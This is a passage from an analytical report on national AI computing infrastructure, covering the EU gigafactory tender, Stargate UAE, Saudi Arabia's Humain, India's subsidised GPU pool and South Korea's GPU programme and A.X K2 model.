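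EuroHPC's schedule allows about two months between the deadline and the signing of contracts, and consortia then have up to 18 months to open their sites. Large sites could therefore open as late as August 2028 and medium ones as late as October 2028, if nothing else slips. The second phase can take another year after its funding arrives, so full-size gigafactories are unlikely before 2029. The delay is less harmful because bidders must install the latest chips, rather than those that were new when the Commission announced the plan.

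### American chips under European control

EuroHPC wants gigafactories to be under European control. A company or public body controlled from within the EU must lead each consortium, qualified staff in the EU must operate the site, and operational data must stay in the EU under the law of a member state.

The chips will almost certainly be American. EuroHPC's conversion table lists eight products from Nvidia, two from AMD and one from Google. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to their hardware, according to its announcement, *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*.

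This gives consortia a choice of vendor but leaves them exposed to American law. EuroHPC JU wants the sites to be immune to interference under foreign laws, but its June briefing also told bidders that operators using US chips would have to guarantee compliance with any US restrictions on how the chips are used. A European operator can keep its customers' data out of reach of an American cloud company, but the US government could still restrict who uses the chips. If the United States stopped exports altogether, installed machines would keep running, and the damage at first would be to expansion and repairs.

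The tender encourages competition between vendors, though it measures their chips crudely. EuroHPC divides each chip's hourly price by its score in the conversion table. AMD's MI355X scores 2.32 and Nvidia's B200 scores 3.20, so an MI355X at €2.32 an hour would rank equally with a B200 at €3.20. The scores come from vendors' specifications, so they would not reflect differences like the fivefold gap in cost per token between Nvidia's and AMD's chips on GLM 5.3. Price counts for a quarter of the final score and a separate technical assessment counts for half, so the evaluators could mark down a chip with poor software.

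European accelerators have a much smaller role. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add them by the second phase if they are mature and competitive. Neither EuroHPC's conversion table nor InferenceX includes one, so there is no comparable evidence that a European chip can serve a leading model at a competitive cost. The nearest prospect of a customer is Deutsche Telekom's AI data centre in Munich. Germany's digital minister has said it will use chips from Sparxity, a Dresden start-up, in future, Bayerische Staatszeitung reports.

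Software may take even longer. Consortia must have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software working within four years of a site's opening, which could mean 2032 for a site that opens in mid-2028. Even then, the kernels underneath would depend on CUDA or another American vendor's software as long as the chips were American.

### Expensive electricity and empty machines

Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report that McNeil cites. Electricity is a small part of a chip's hourly cost, so the higher price raises the cost per token only modestly.

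If a B200 has a total cost of ownership (TCO) of $1.73 an hour and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, its electricity costs 14 cents an hour at seven cents a kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of electricity would add 8% to the cost per token, and tripling it would add 16%. In the test of Qwen3.5 described earlier, the cost of a million tokens would rise from $0.22 to $0.24 if the price doubled and to $0.26 if it tripled.

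Waiting for a grid connection can be about as expensive. If chips sit unused for the first six months of a four-year useful life, their purchase cost per token rises by 14%. EuroHPC's power requirements may make connections harder to get than necessary. A medium site could reach its minimum computing power with about 16,500 of Nvidia's GB300s, which would draw some 50 megawatts even at 3 kilowatts each. EuroHPC asks for 120 megawatts, although bidders can argue for less. The spare power would let a site expand later, but the consortium has to secure it first.

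Idle chips would raise costs more than either. At a site that is busy 50% of the time instead of 80%, each token costs 60% more. Finding enough customers therefore matters more than cheap electricity.

### The private sites in Munich and Paris

Deutsche Telekom has already found customers for a smaller site in Munich, which it opened without state money in February 2026, five months before the gigafactory call came out. Bernhard reports in *Ausverkauft* that the site is sold out and that the company will spend almost €250 million to double the number of chips, adding Nvidia B300s to the existing B200s. Siemens and Daimler Truck are among the customers, and a German language model called Soofi is being trained there.

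After the expansion, the site will have 20 megawatts, roughly the minimum EuroHPC expects for the first phase of a large gigafactory. Ferri Abolhassan, who runs Telekom's IT services business, said he could easily fill six or seven more floors. He said money, land and even electricity are available, and the hard part is finding enough paying customers. He added that customers mostly want Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and that the site's other class of cards is harder to sell and needs more explaining. A new European accelerator would probably be even harder to sell.

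Telekom is much less enthusiastic about the EU's offer. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said that public purchases were originally expected to fill 30–35% of a gigafactory, but would fill 10–15% at most under the tender. He also objected that operators would have to keep 60% of their capacity available for the public sector, and said Telekom's investors couldn't finance the project on these terms.

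His figure of 10–15% looks plausible. For the first phase of a large site, the EU and national governments would together spend €400 million over five years, or €80 million a year. At €1 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would be enough to rent about 9,100 of them around the clock, or 23% of the smallest site allowed. At €2 an hour, it would be 11%. Höttges would benefit from better terms, and he still wants to build a gigafactory in Bavaria if Telekom can make money from it.

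Mistral, the French company behind the chatbot Le Chat, runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres at its Paris campus. It is the clearest example of a European model developer with large computing capacity of its own, but McNeil writes that it hasn't kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek. DeepSeek has had to work around a shortage of chips, so a lack of European computing power can't be the only reason Mistral is behind.

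### Should governments buy computing power?

Supporters mainly worry about depending on American cloud companies. The five largest providers in the EU are all American. The Commission report that McNeil cites warns that this dependence exposes data to foreign governments and could interrupt essential services. The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, makes a similar case for gigafactories in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026). France has promised to buy €100 million of computing time for its public administrations, including hospitals and research. A hospital may reasonably pay more per token to keep patients' records under European control.

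Research is another good reason to build public machines, because a university can't outbid Siemens for time on a sold-out commercial site. The AI factories also give start-ups and small companies free support. Even a modest public machine can be valuable to people who would otherwise have no access to one.

The case for bargaining power is weaker. All seven gigafactories together would buy only a few days' worth of Nvidia's output, and each consortium would negotiate separately. A bidder might get a better price from Nvidia by threatening to choose AMD or Google, but any large private buyer can do that too.

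Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the sites may serve the companies they were supposed to make Europe less dependent on. EuroHPC allows large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft to be anchor customers, which rent a big share of the capacity for years. The services these companies sell using that capacity would be exempt from most of the sovereignty rules. European demand may be too small to fill a gigafactory at first, which would give its operator good reason to accept such a customer.

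EuroHPC responds that these contracts can keep a site in business while European demand grows. Operators must screen all users, including the anchor customers' users, and plan to bring in more European ones over time. This is a sensible way to finance a data centre, but capacity leased to Amazon for five years isn't available to a European start-up in that time, even if it counts towards a site's 100,000 H100-equivalents.

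Open Future also doubts that European developers will need machines of this size. The queue for Telekom's site is evidence of strong demand from industry, but most of it comes from companies testing vehicles, simulating factories and adapting existing models. Those customers can share many medium-sized sites. Only a developer training a leading model needs tens of thousands of chips in one place, and very few companies in Europe are attempting that.

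## Stargate UAE and Saudi Arabia's Humain

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have the money and energy for very large data centres, but unlike EU countries they need the US government's permission to import the best chips. Each country works mainly through one company. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is building a campus that includes Stargate UAE, a cluster for OpenAI. Humain, which belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, rents out computing power and sells AI services.

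The table shows how far each had got by early December 2026.

| Stage | Stargate UAE | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 1 GW, on a 5 GW campus | 500 MW of AMD chips and 500 MW of Nvidia's, with higher targets since |
| Chips licensed | 35,000 for G42 in 2025, with separate licences for others; no licence needed for listed buyers since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 |
| Chips delivered | First shipment in May 2026 | Some AMD chips; a new Nvidia order due from late 2026 |
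| Powered | Two buildings for 200 MW, now starting tests | The AMD systems |
| Open to users | Not yet | The AMD systems, since August 2026 |

### From 5 gigawatts to two buildings

G42 broke ground on a data centre during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the 1-gigawatt centre as the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus, the largest planned outside the United States. The companies involved soon named that first part Stargate UAE. According to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026.

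The companies didn't say how many chips that meant. The New Arab's *'Stargate UAE' AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate by the analysts TrendForce that a rack of 72 chips draws about 140 kilowatts:

200,000 kW ÷ 140 kW × 72 = 103,000 chips

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* puts the same 200 megawatts at 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is about three times the computing power Huawei's Horinger campus had in August 2026, and roughly a fifth of what SpaceX's Colossus 2 has.

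The first licences, later in 2025, covered several billion dollars of Nvidia chips for Stargate UAE, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact* notes that they excluded G42 itself. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*). By TrendForce's figure, 35,000 chips need 68 megawatts, so G42's full allowance would have filled about a third of the first two buildings. The chips for the remaining space had to come under other companies' licences or later approvals.

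The first batch of Nvidia chips reached the UAE in May 2026. Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced the shipment without giving its size (The National, *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips*, 2026).

The buildings took longer than their promoters expected. *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* (UAE Preferred) gave the third quarter of 2026 as the launch date for the first 200 megawatts. On 8 December, *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that the first two buildings were complete. They are now entering commissioning, in which engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before the site takes on work, and G42's data-centre company, Khazna, is preparing for the next phase (Telecompaper, *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). The first real use could easily slip into 2027, depending on how long the tests take.

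Epoch AI gives the site's current capacity as zero, with 200 megawatts projected for 1 December. The zero is weak evidence of the site's current state, because Epoch's newest satellite image was from November 2025, when both buildings were half-built. The December announcements suggest the projection was only slightly too early.

Some official claims are further from what has been built. In July, Almheiri wrote for the UAE's embassy that the campus would bring 500 megawatts online in 2026 (*Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality*, 2026). The two finished buildings provide 200 megawatts. A separate 100-megawatt site in Ajman would bring the total to 300, and Khazna is about to hand that site over, according to MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026).

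### A campus within range of Iran

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and some of their services were still disrupted in September. A month after the attacks, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it next to an air base that hosts American aircraft. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes both events.

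The UAE then began to revise its plan, according to six people cited in Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). It would replace the planned 10-square-mile campus with smaller sites around the country, some of them underground, with blast-resistant concrete and air defences. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the new plan, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

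As in China, dispersal harms training more than serving, but a signal takes only about a millisecond to travel by optical fibre between sites 200 kilometres apart. The extra building costs may also matter less than they seem to. Even if hardening raised the cost of both electricity and data-centre rent by half, the cost per token would rise by less than 10%.

A delay would be more serious. Epoch AI projects 1 gigawatt by January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion, but its timetable assumes that eight more buildings go up at nearly the same time. A redesign could easily push back the completion date.

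### Who may receive the chips

The UAE has had its own US export rules since 10 July 2026. BIS, the US export-control agency, still requires a licence to send advanced AI chips there, unless the recipient company and all end users of the chips are on an approved list. The table is based on the text of *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) in the Federal Register.

| Recipient in the UAE | Can it receive chips without a licence? |
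|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes, but state-owned companies, contractors and grantees are not covered |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Until 6 April 2027, unless they become US companies |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes, with no expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but BIS intends to look favourably on its applications |

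Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary should decide within 30 days. Being on the list doesn't override other US rules, such as those against helping weapons programmes. A lawyer's reading by Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, stresses that exporters must check every end user and not just the buyer. (They give G42's deadline as 10 April.)

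It is less clear whether a hospital that rents computing time from Core42 is an end user. BIS doesn't normally count cloud computing as an export, so the hospital probably doesn't need to be on the list. American officials want to monitor such customers another way.

G42 has agreed to run American chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. Approved companies must follow physical and computer security rules and accept regular audits, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*. The rules draw on US government standards (Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*). G42 has also promised a "common operating picture", a monitoring system that would let US officials confirm who is using its clusters. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* describes cryptographic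 tracking of every workload.

Official accounts differ on how much of this monitoring exists. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build it (Combs 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). In April the State Department called the security environment operational but said that G42 and its partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). By July Almheiri was saying that it already gave US partners continuous visibility. Even a complete log could show which account used a chip, but a front company for a banned customer would look like any other account until somebody investigated it.

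The UAE also pays for access with investment. Al Otaiba describes the 1-gigawatt cluster and Emirati spending on digital infrastructure in the United States as two parts of one deal. The UAE's wider pledge of $1.4 trillion covers far more than AI and is about 37 times Epoch AI's estimate of Stargate UAE's cost. Saudi Arabia pledged up to $1 trillion to American companies when it got its own chip deal, according to Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026).

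### Capacity in Abu Dhabi, control elsewhere

The plan was always for American companies to run most of the campus. The 2025 agreement reportedly allows the UAE up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, which would be about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's total output in 2026. But according to press reports at the time, only a fifth of them would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the country. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips at Stargate UAE and OpenAI uses them.

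Under that arrangement, the UAE is more like a landlord than a country with its own supercomputer. It controls the land, electricity and building permits, so it could shut the site down, but it would find it much harder to use the site against its operators' wishes. OpenAI and Oracle run the machines and must obey US law, under which a court can order them to hand over data they store abroad. If the UAE seized the cluster, the chips would still work, but the country would lose OpenAI's models, Nvidia's support and all future deliveries.

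The exemption for government agencies gives the UAE more control than Stargate does, though it has attracted less attention. A ministry can now import GB300s, run them with its own staff and serve an open model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and no foreign operator could shut the system down. The ministry would still depend on BIS to allow its next chip imports, and it couldn't transfer the machines to a state-owned oil company without approval.

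G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that it can keep buying chips after April 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The company had already removed Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024. TNW argues that American ownership is the only arrangement that wouldn't need renewing, which is slightly too strong because the rule also lets G42 apply to stay on the list, and BIS could change the rule for American owners too. But G42 needs chips for a multi-gigawatt campus and can't plan comfortably around an approval that may lapse in months. If it sells, the UAE would keep its chip supply but give up control of the company that was supposed to provide national capacity.

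The EU, by contrast, insists on European operators for its gigafactories, which won't open before about 2028. The UAE accepted American operators and has buildings ready for 2.5 times the computing power that the smallest of the EU's large gigafactories would have at full size. Much of that difference comes from money and construction speed, so the UAE's willingness to give up control does not explain all of it.

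### Is the deal good for the United States?

Critics worry mainly about China. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the July rule gave G42 free access despite concerns that technology could leak to China, and pointed out that the royal behind G42 had bought 49% of a Trump family cryptocurrency business. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also quotes a former Commerce official who said that the new system leaves no room for debate inside the administration. Under the old system, officials could argue over each licence. Helberg has rejected any link between the cryptocurrency deal and the chips, and says that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 has cut its ties with China.

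Supporters say that selling chips under strict rules keeps other countries on American technology. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, argues that clear standards give emerging markets a reason to choose American chips over Chinese ones. This argument is weaker while China has few chips to sell. Huawei can't meet demand at home, so for now a Gulf state that turned away from American suppliers would mostly get fewer chips. Washington therefore has a lot of room to set conditions, at least until Chinese production grows.

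### Humain's targets and its chips

Saudi Arabia didn't get the UAE's exemption, so Humain still depends on licences. Its early targets were 500 megawatts of AMD systems and 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems within five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*. Particle.news' *U.S. Clears Nvidia AI Chip Exports to Saudi Humain and UAE’s G42*, an aggregator's summary, mentions later, larger targets of about 600,000 Nvidia GPUs and a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI.

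The strongest evidence of working capacity is for AMD's chips. In late August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that MI355X systems were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers (TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026)). The three companies plan up to 250 megawatts more from 2027 and up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). The MI355X's InferenceX results are a reasonable guide to how well the current systems can serve a leading model.

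Humain's latest Nvidia plan, announced in October, is for up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs, which is less than 5% of its 600,000-GPU target. The first installations are due by the end of 2026, with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems following in 2027 (EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026)). Humain may still need another licence, because the 2025 approval counts chips in GB300-equivalents and a Rubin chip is far more powerful than a GB300.

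An unnamed American customer will take 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are spread evenly across the 84 megawatts, Saudi companies and everyone else would share about 11,000 GPUs in the remaining 34. This is a useful amount, with somewhat more power than Deutsche Telekom will have in Munich, but it is a small fraction of what the headlines suggest.

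Money is tighter for Humain than one might expect. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public and raise billions from outside investors while the Saudi government restrains its spending. Hancock (2026), in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, adds that finding customers could be difficult. In November Humain arranged $667 million of financing with Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). Epoch AI's estimate for Stargate UAE implies a cost of $38 million per megawatt, including chips. At that rate, 84 megawatts would cost about $3.2 billion, and $667 million would pay for about 18 megawatts.

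### Cerebras, Groq and Qualcomm

Both countries have also bought from smaller American chip companies. Two of these, Cerebras and Groq, keep a model's parameters in on-chip SRAM instead of HBM. Cerebras makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21,000 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, over 2,600 times as much as Nvidia's B300. Groq's first chip is of ordinary size, with 0.23 gigabytes of SRAM and 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth. Such chips can decode very quickly for a single user because they read the parameters so fast. But SRAM takes up far more silicon per byte than HBM. Holding the 800 gigabytes of DeepSeek V4 Pro would take at least 19 Cerebras wafers or about 3,500 Groq chips, compared with three B300s. The KV cache also needs space, which limits how many users can share the cost of the chips.

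Groq and Cerebras both sell tokens. In August 2025 Groq offered OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b at over 500 tokens a second, for $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.75 per million output tokens, and worked with Humain to launch it in Saudi Arabia. Cerebras advertised up to 3,000 tokens a second for the same model, at $0.25 and $0.69. These launch prices were low for such fast service, but they are a poor guide to the price of a leading model, because gpt-oss-120b is less than a tenth of the size of V4 Pro. They also don't show what the tokens cost to produce. SemiAnalysis's list of chips on InferenceX includes neither company's chips.

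Only Cerebras's chips have trained a well-known model for the region. Groq's are designed just for inference. In 2023 G42 used Condor Galaxy 1, a Cerebras supercomputer that it had paid for, to train Jais, an Arabic and English model. Jais had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 395 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²² operations, roughly a three-hundredth of the computation used to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Jais shows that the chips can train a useful model, but it is very weak evidence that they could train a leading one. The supercomputer was in California, so G42 needed no export licence for it, but it was entirely subject to American law.

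Qualcomm, best known for phone processors, signed a non-binding memorandum with Humain in May 2025. Humain later set a target of deploying 200 megawatts of Qualcomm's AI200 and AI250 inference systems, starting in 2026. An AI200 card has 768 gigabytes of slow, cheap LPDDR memory, so two cards could hold V4 Pro. The design should suit customers who can accept slower answers in order to run large models cheaply, though there is no independent test of its cost per token.

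G42 also considered AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm for its Abu Dhabi campus, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025). G42 was Cerebras's biggest customer in late 2025, but was no longer listed as an investor after the two companies' ties had delayed Cerebras's plans to go public (Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025)). All three chipmakers' advanced chips fall under the same US export rules as Nvidia's, and the UAE isn't looking for a way around them. In May 2026, Al Otaiba said of American technology, "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying". The choice among American designers has also narrowed, since Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder in December 2025.

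## India and South Korea

India and South Korea both want their own AI models, and both depend on Nvidia for most of the chips. India's government subsidizes local companies and researchers who rent accelerators from private firms. South Korea's government buys accelerators itself, funds companies to build national models, and supports two Korean chip designers, Rebellions and FuriosaAI.

The table shows how far each country had got by early December 2026.

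| Stage | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Over 38,000 chips in a shared pool, and a tender for 10,000 more | 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, including 50,000 for the government |
| Financed | ₹45.6 billion ($550 million) over five years | 2.1 trillion won ($1.6 billion) for 2026, with 3.85 trillion proposed for 2027 |
| Chips delivered and powered | Over 17,300 by June 2025 | About 10,000 from the 2025 budget, and some from 2026 |
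| Open to users | Yes, through an online portal | Yes, to 215 projects |
| Running leading models | Sarvam's models, with up to 105 billion parameters | SK Telecom's A.X K2, near the best open models on some tests |

### India's rented pool

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, 44% of it for computing, according to the Hindustan Times. Private companies supply the chips for the mission's pool, so the mission doesn't buy them. The companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and any company that wants to supply that type has to match the lowest bid. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies then apply for time, and the government pays part of the price.

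This method keeps prices low but puts off some suppliers. In the first round, ten companies offered 18,693 chips but matched the lowest bids for only about 14,000. The pool has since grown to more than 38,000 chips, according to Singh (2026) in *India's AI compute race*, but listed chips are not necessarily installed. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reports that by June 2025 suppliers had installed about half of the 34,333 chips approved at the time.

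The average lowest bid after three rounds was about ₹115 ($1.39) an hour, and about ₹140 ($1.69) for Nvidia's H100, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). After the subsidy, users pay around ₹65 ($0.78). The conversions use 83 rupees to the dollar, the same rate as the mission's official dollar budget.

But the H100 is an old chip. Before the subsidy, it costs about as much per hour as a B200 costs a large owner ($1.73, based on the Ironwood test), and the B200 is more than twice as fast. The subsidy therefore does little more than make up for the hardware's age, although a small Indian company couldn't get a B200 at that price anyway.

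### Sarvam and 237 smaller projects

Sarvam, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages, received the largest allocation, 4,096 H100s from the cloud company Yotta. Outlook Business puts the project's cost at ₹2.47 billion and the subsidy at 40% of that. But it also reports that the government pays the full computing bill for companies building large general-purpose models, known as foundation models.

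A government stake in Sarvam may explain the difference. The government is due to take 1–2% of the company through instruments tied to the subsidised computing, in a funding round that values Sarvam at $1.5 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. The other 60% of the project's cost is about $18 million, or 1.2% of that valuation.

By August 2026 Sarvam had launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) also lists a speech model from Gnani.AI, multilingual models from BharatGen and a video model from Avataar AI.

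Sarvam's models probably weren't small for lack of computing power. At ₹140 per GPU-hour, ₹2.47 billion pays for 4,096 H100s for about six months. If the chips reached a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of 40% and lost 10% of their time, they would need about 79 days to do as much computation as Meituan used for the 1.6-trillion-parameter LongCat-2.0.

Most other users get far less. The government has approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects, an average of about seven months on an eight-chip server for each. That total would occupy all 38,000 chips for only ten days. It probably leaves out the foundation models, since Sarvam's allocation alone would be nearly twice as large. Adding Sarvam's hours would bring the total to about 27 million, or 8% of what 38,000 chips can provide in a year.

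### Unused chips and a three-month wait

In October 2026 a senior Indian official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" of GPUs in the country. Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that start-ups were waiting three to four months for GPUs. Juspay, a payments company, said it could afford more but couldn't get them.

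Both accounts can be true because the pool doesn't offer what these companies want. Juspay wants GPUs allocated to it, and the robotics company CynLr is waiting for cards it has ordered. The pool mostly rents out time, often for short periods. Even at $0.78 an hour, a company with paying customers can't rely on a machine that may be unavailable the next week. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant whom Singh interviewed, says a seven-day limit on leases makes the pool risky for fine-tuning. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, says many of the chips suit inference better than training a leading model, and that an earlier national system, AIRAWAT, had outages.

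India's government has responded by letting suppliers sell computing time to foreign customers at commercial rates. In the latest round, for 10,000 chips, it will also buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it to users as they apply. This should please bidders, who had objected to rising costs and short contracts, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*.

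But it also means that the government, rather than the supplier, will pay for idle chips. Five years of access to 10,000 chips is 438 million chip-hours, which would cost ₹50 billion at the average price of ₹115 an hour, more than the mission's whole computing budget. If users paid ₹65 an hour and used every hour, the government would recover ₹28 billion. At half use, it would recover ₹14 billion.

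### What buyers chose when they had a choice

India's pool could be a good test of whether users will accept other chips, because it has included accelerators from AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google as well as Nvidia. But the published totals don't break down hours by chip type. The large allocations described in Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* are all Nvidia H100s, including Sarvam's and another 200 for Bhashini, the government's translation service.

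Suppliers, who lose money on chips that nobody rents, also offer mainly Nvidia's. H100s and H200s made up 77% of the chips in the first round. Vensysco, one of the few companies to offer Amazon's chips, proposed 2,000 H100s but only 100 Trainium and 200 Inferentia2 chips, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. Yotta has offered 17,000 of Nvidia's B300s in the fourth round.

This is weaker evidence against the alternatives than it seems, because they were rarely a bargain. AMD's MI300X cost ₹168 an hour, 20% more than an H100, though it has more memory. Bids published by India's e-governance division, NeGD (2025), include a machine with 16 first-generation Trainium chips for ₹945 an hour, or ₹59 per chip. Each chip has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for an H100, so Trainium costs slightly more per gigabyte. Only Intel's Gaudi 2, at about ₹57 an hour, was clearly cheap. Indian users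 who chose an H100 therefore often got the better-supported chip at a similar or lower price. The pool doesn't show whether they would switch if a rival chip cost half as much and ran the same model equally well.

### South Korea's 260,000 GPUs

In October 2025 Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 GPUs. Samsung, SK Group, Hyundai and the government were each to get 50,000, and the internet company Naver 60,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, and the Korean government met the company the next day to confirm that the plan still stood. Industry observers were less sure, because Huang often relied on verbal agreements (Nam 2026, *Gov't says Nvidia's Korea pledges remain intact despite Jensen Huang's exit*).

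The ministry's update reported progress only on the government's own share. The government had "secured" the equivalent of about 21,000 B200s, which seems to include orders as well as deliveries. A vice minister said that 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 budget had arrived (CNA (2026), in *South Korea says Nvidia issues won't affect contracted GPU supplies*). In June 2026 the government chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice to supply about 10,000 more, including Vera Rubin chips, for about 2 trillion won (최 (2026), in *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급*).

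Small companies and universities have only just begun to use the chips bought in 2026. The first 480 B300s became available to them on 30 October for a free six-week trial, with 8 to 32 chips for each project, according to *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원* (최, 2026).

Another 15,000 chips are meant for a National AI Computing Center in Haenam, in the south-west. The government expects the rest of its 50,000 GPUs by early 2027. Builders broke ground in Haenam only in August 2026 (한 (2026), in *"AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*), so the chips could easily be ready before the building.

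Assigning chips to users hasn't guaranteed that the chips are used much. Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused* reports that 51.8% of 10,104 government GPUs were in use in September 2026. The vice minister said in November that the chips were in use, and a ministry official said that practically all of them had been assigned to users. These statements are compatible if the vice minister counted reserved chips as in use. About 4,900 chips would then have been assigned but idle, and each hour of use would cost almost twice as much as on a fully used system.

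A smaller programme, in which the government rents GPUs from cloud companies, has a similar problem. *정부 지원 GPU 70%, 가동률 50% 미만…AI 자원 관리 공백* (남 and 한, 2026) reports that 73% of the 478 chips allotted in 2026 ran at less than half their capacity. The ministry replied that use varies a lot with the research schedule. That is reasonable for any one project, but when most projects have idle chips, an operator could lend the spare time to others. A lack of skilled staff may also contribute. In a 2023 survey, Korean AI companies rated a lack of staff as a more serious difficulty than a lack of computing power.

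### A.X K2

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, built A.X K2 for the government's national model project. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token. The company trained it from scratch on about 8.5 trillion tokens, and had planned for the training to take about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200s.

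The usual approximation gives the amount of computation:

6 × 33 billion × 8.5 trillion = 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is a sixth of the figure for LongCat-2.0 and about a fourteenth of the estimate for Kimi K3. If training took the planned 70 days, the B200s averaged about a quarter of their peak 16-bit speed. At $1.73 per chip per hour, the chips would have cost about $1.5 million, though experiments, data and staff cost much more. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s could have done the same computation in about two weeks.

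In SK Telecom's own comparison with leading open models, A.X K2 comes first on two mathematics tests, two tests of Korean, and one test of using software tools in telecoms customer service. The company calls the model competitive overall, which suggests that rivals are ahead on other tests. The results are still impressive for so little computation, and A.X K2 beats the company's previous model by more than 30 percentage points on some tests despite training on less text.

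The design also makes the model cheaper to serve. For each new token, the attention step reads at most 2,048 earlier positions, or 1.6% of a conversation of 128,000 tokens. Another change slowed training by about 5% but made the model's internal numbers less extreme, so the model loses less than a point of accuracy when it runs in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format, instead of FP8. At four bits, its parameters take up 344 gigabytes and would fit on two B300s. The model therefore runs best on American chips, at least for now, although it is meant to make Korea less dependent on foreign AI.

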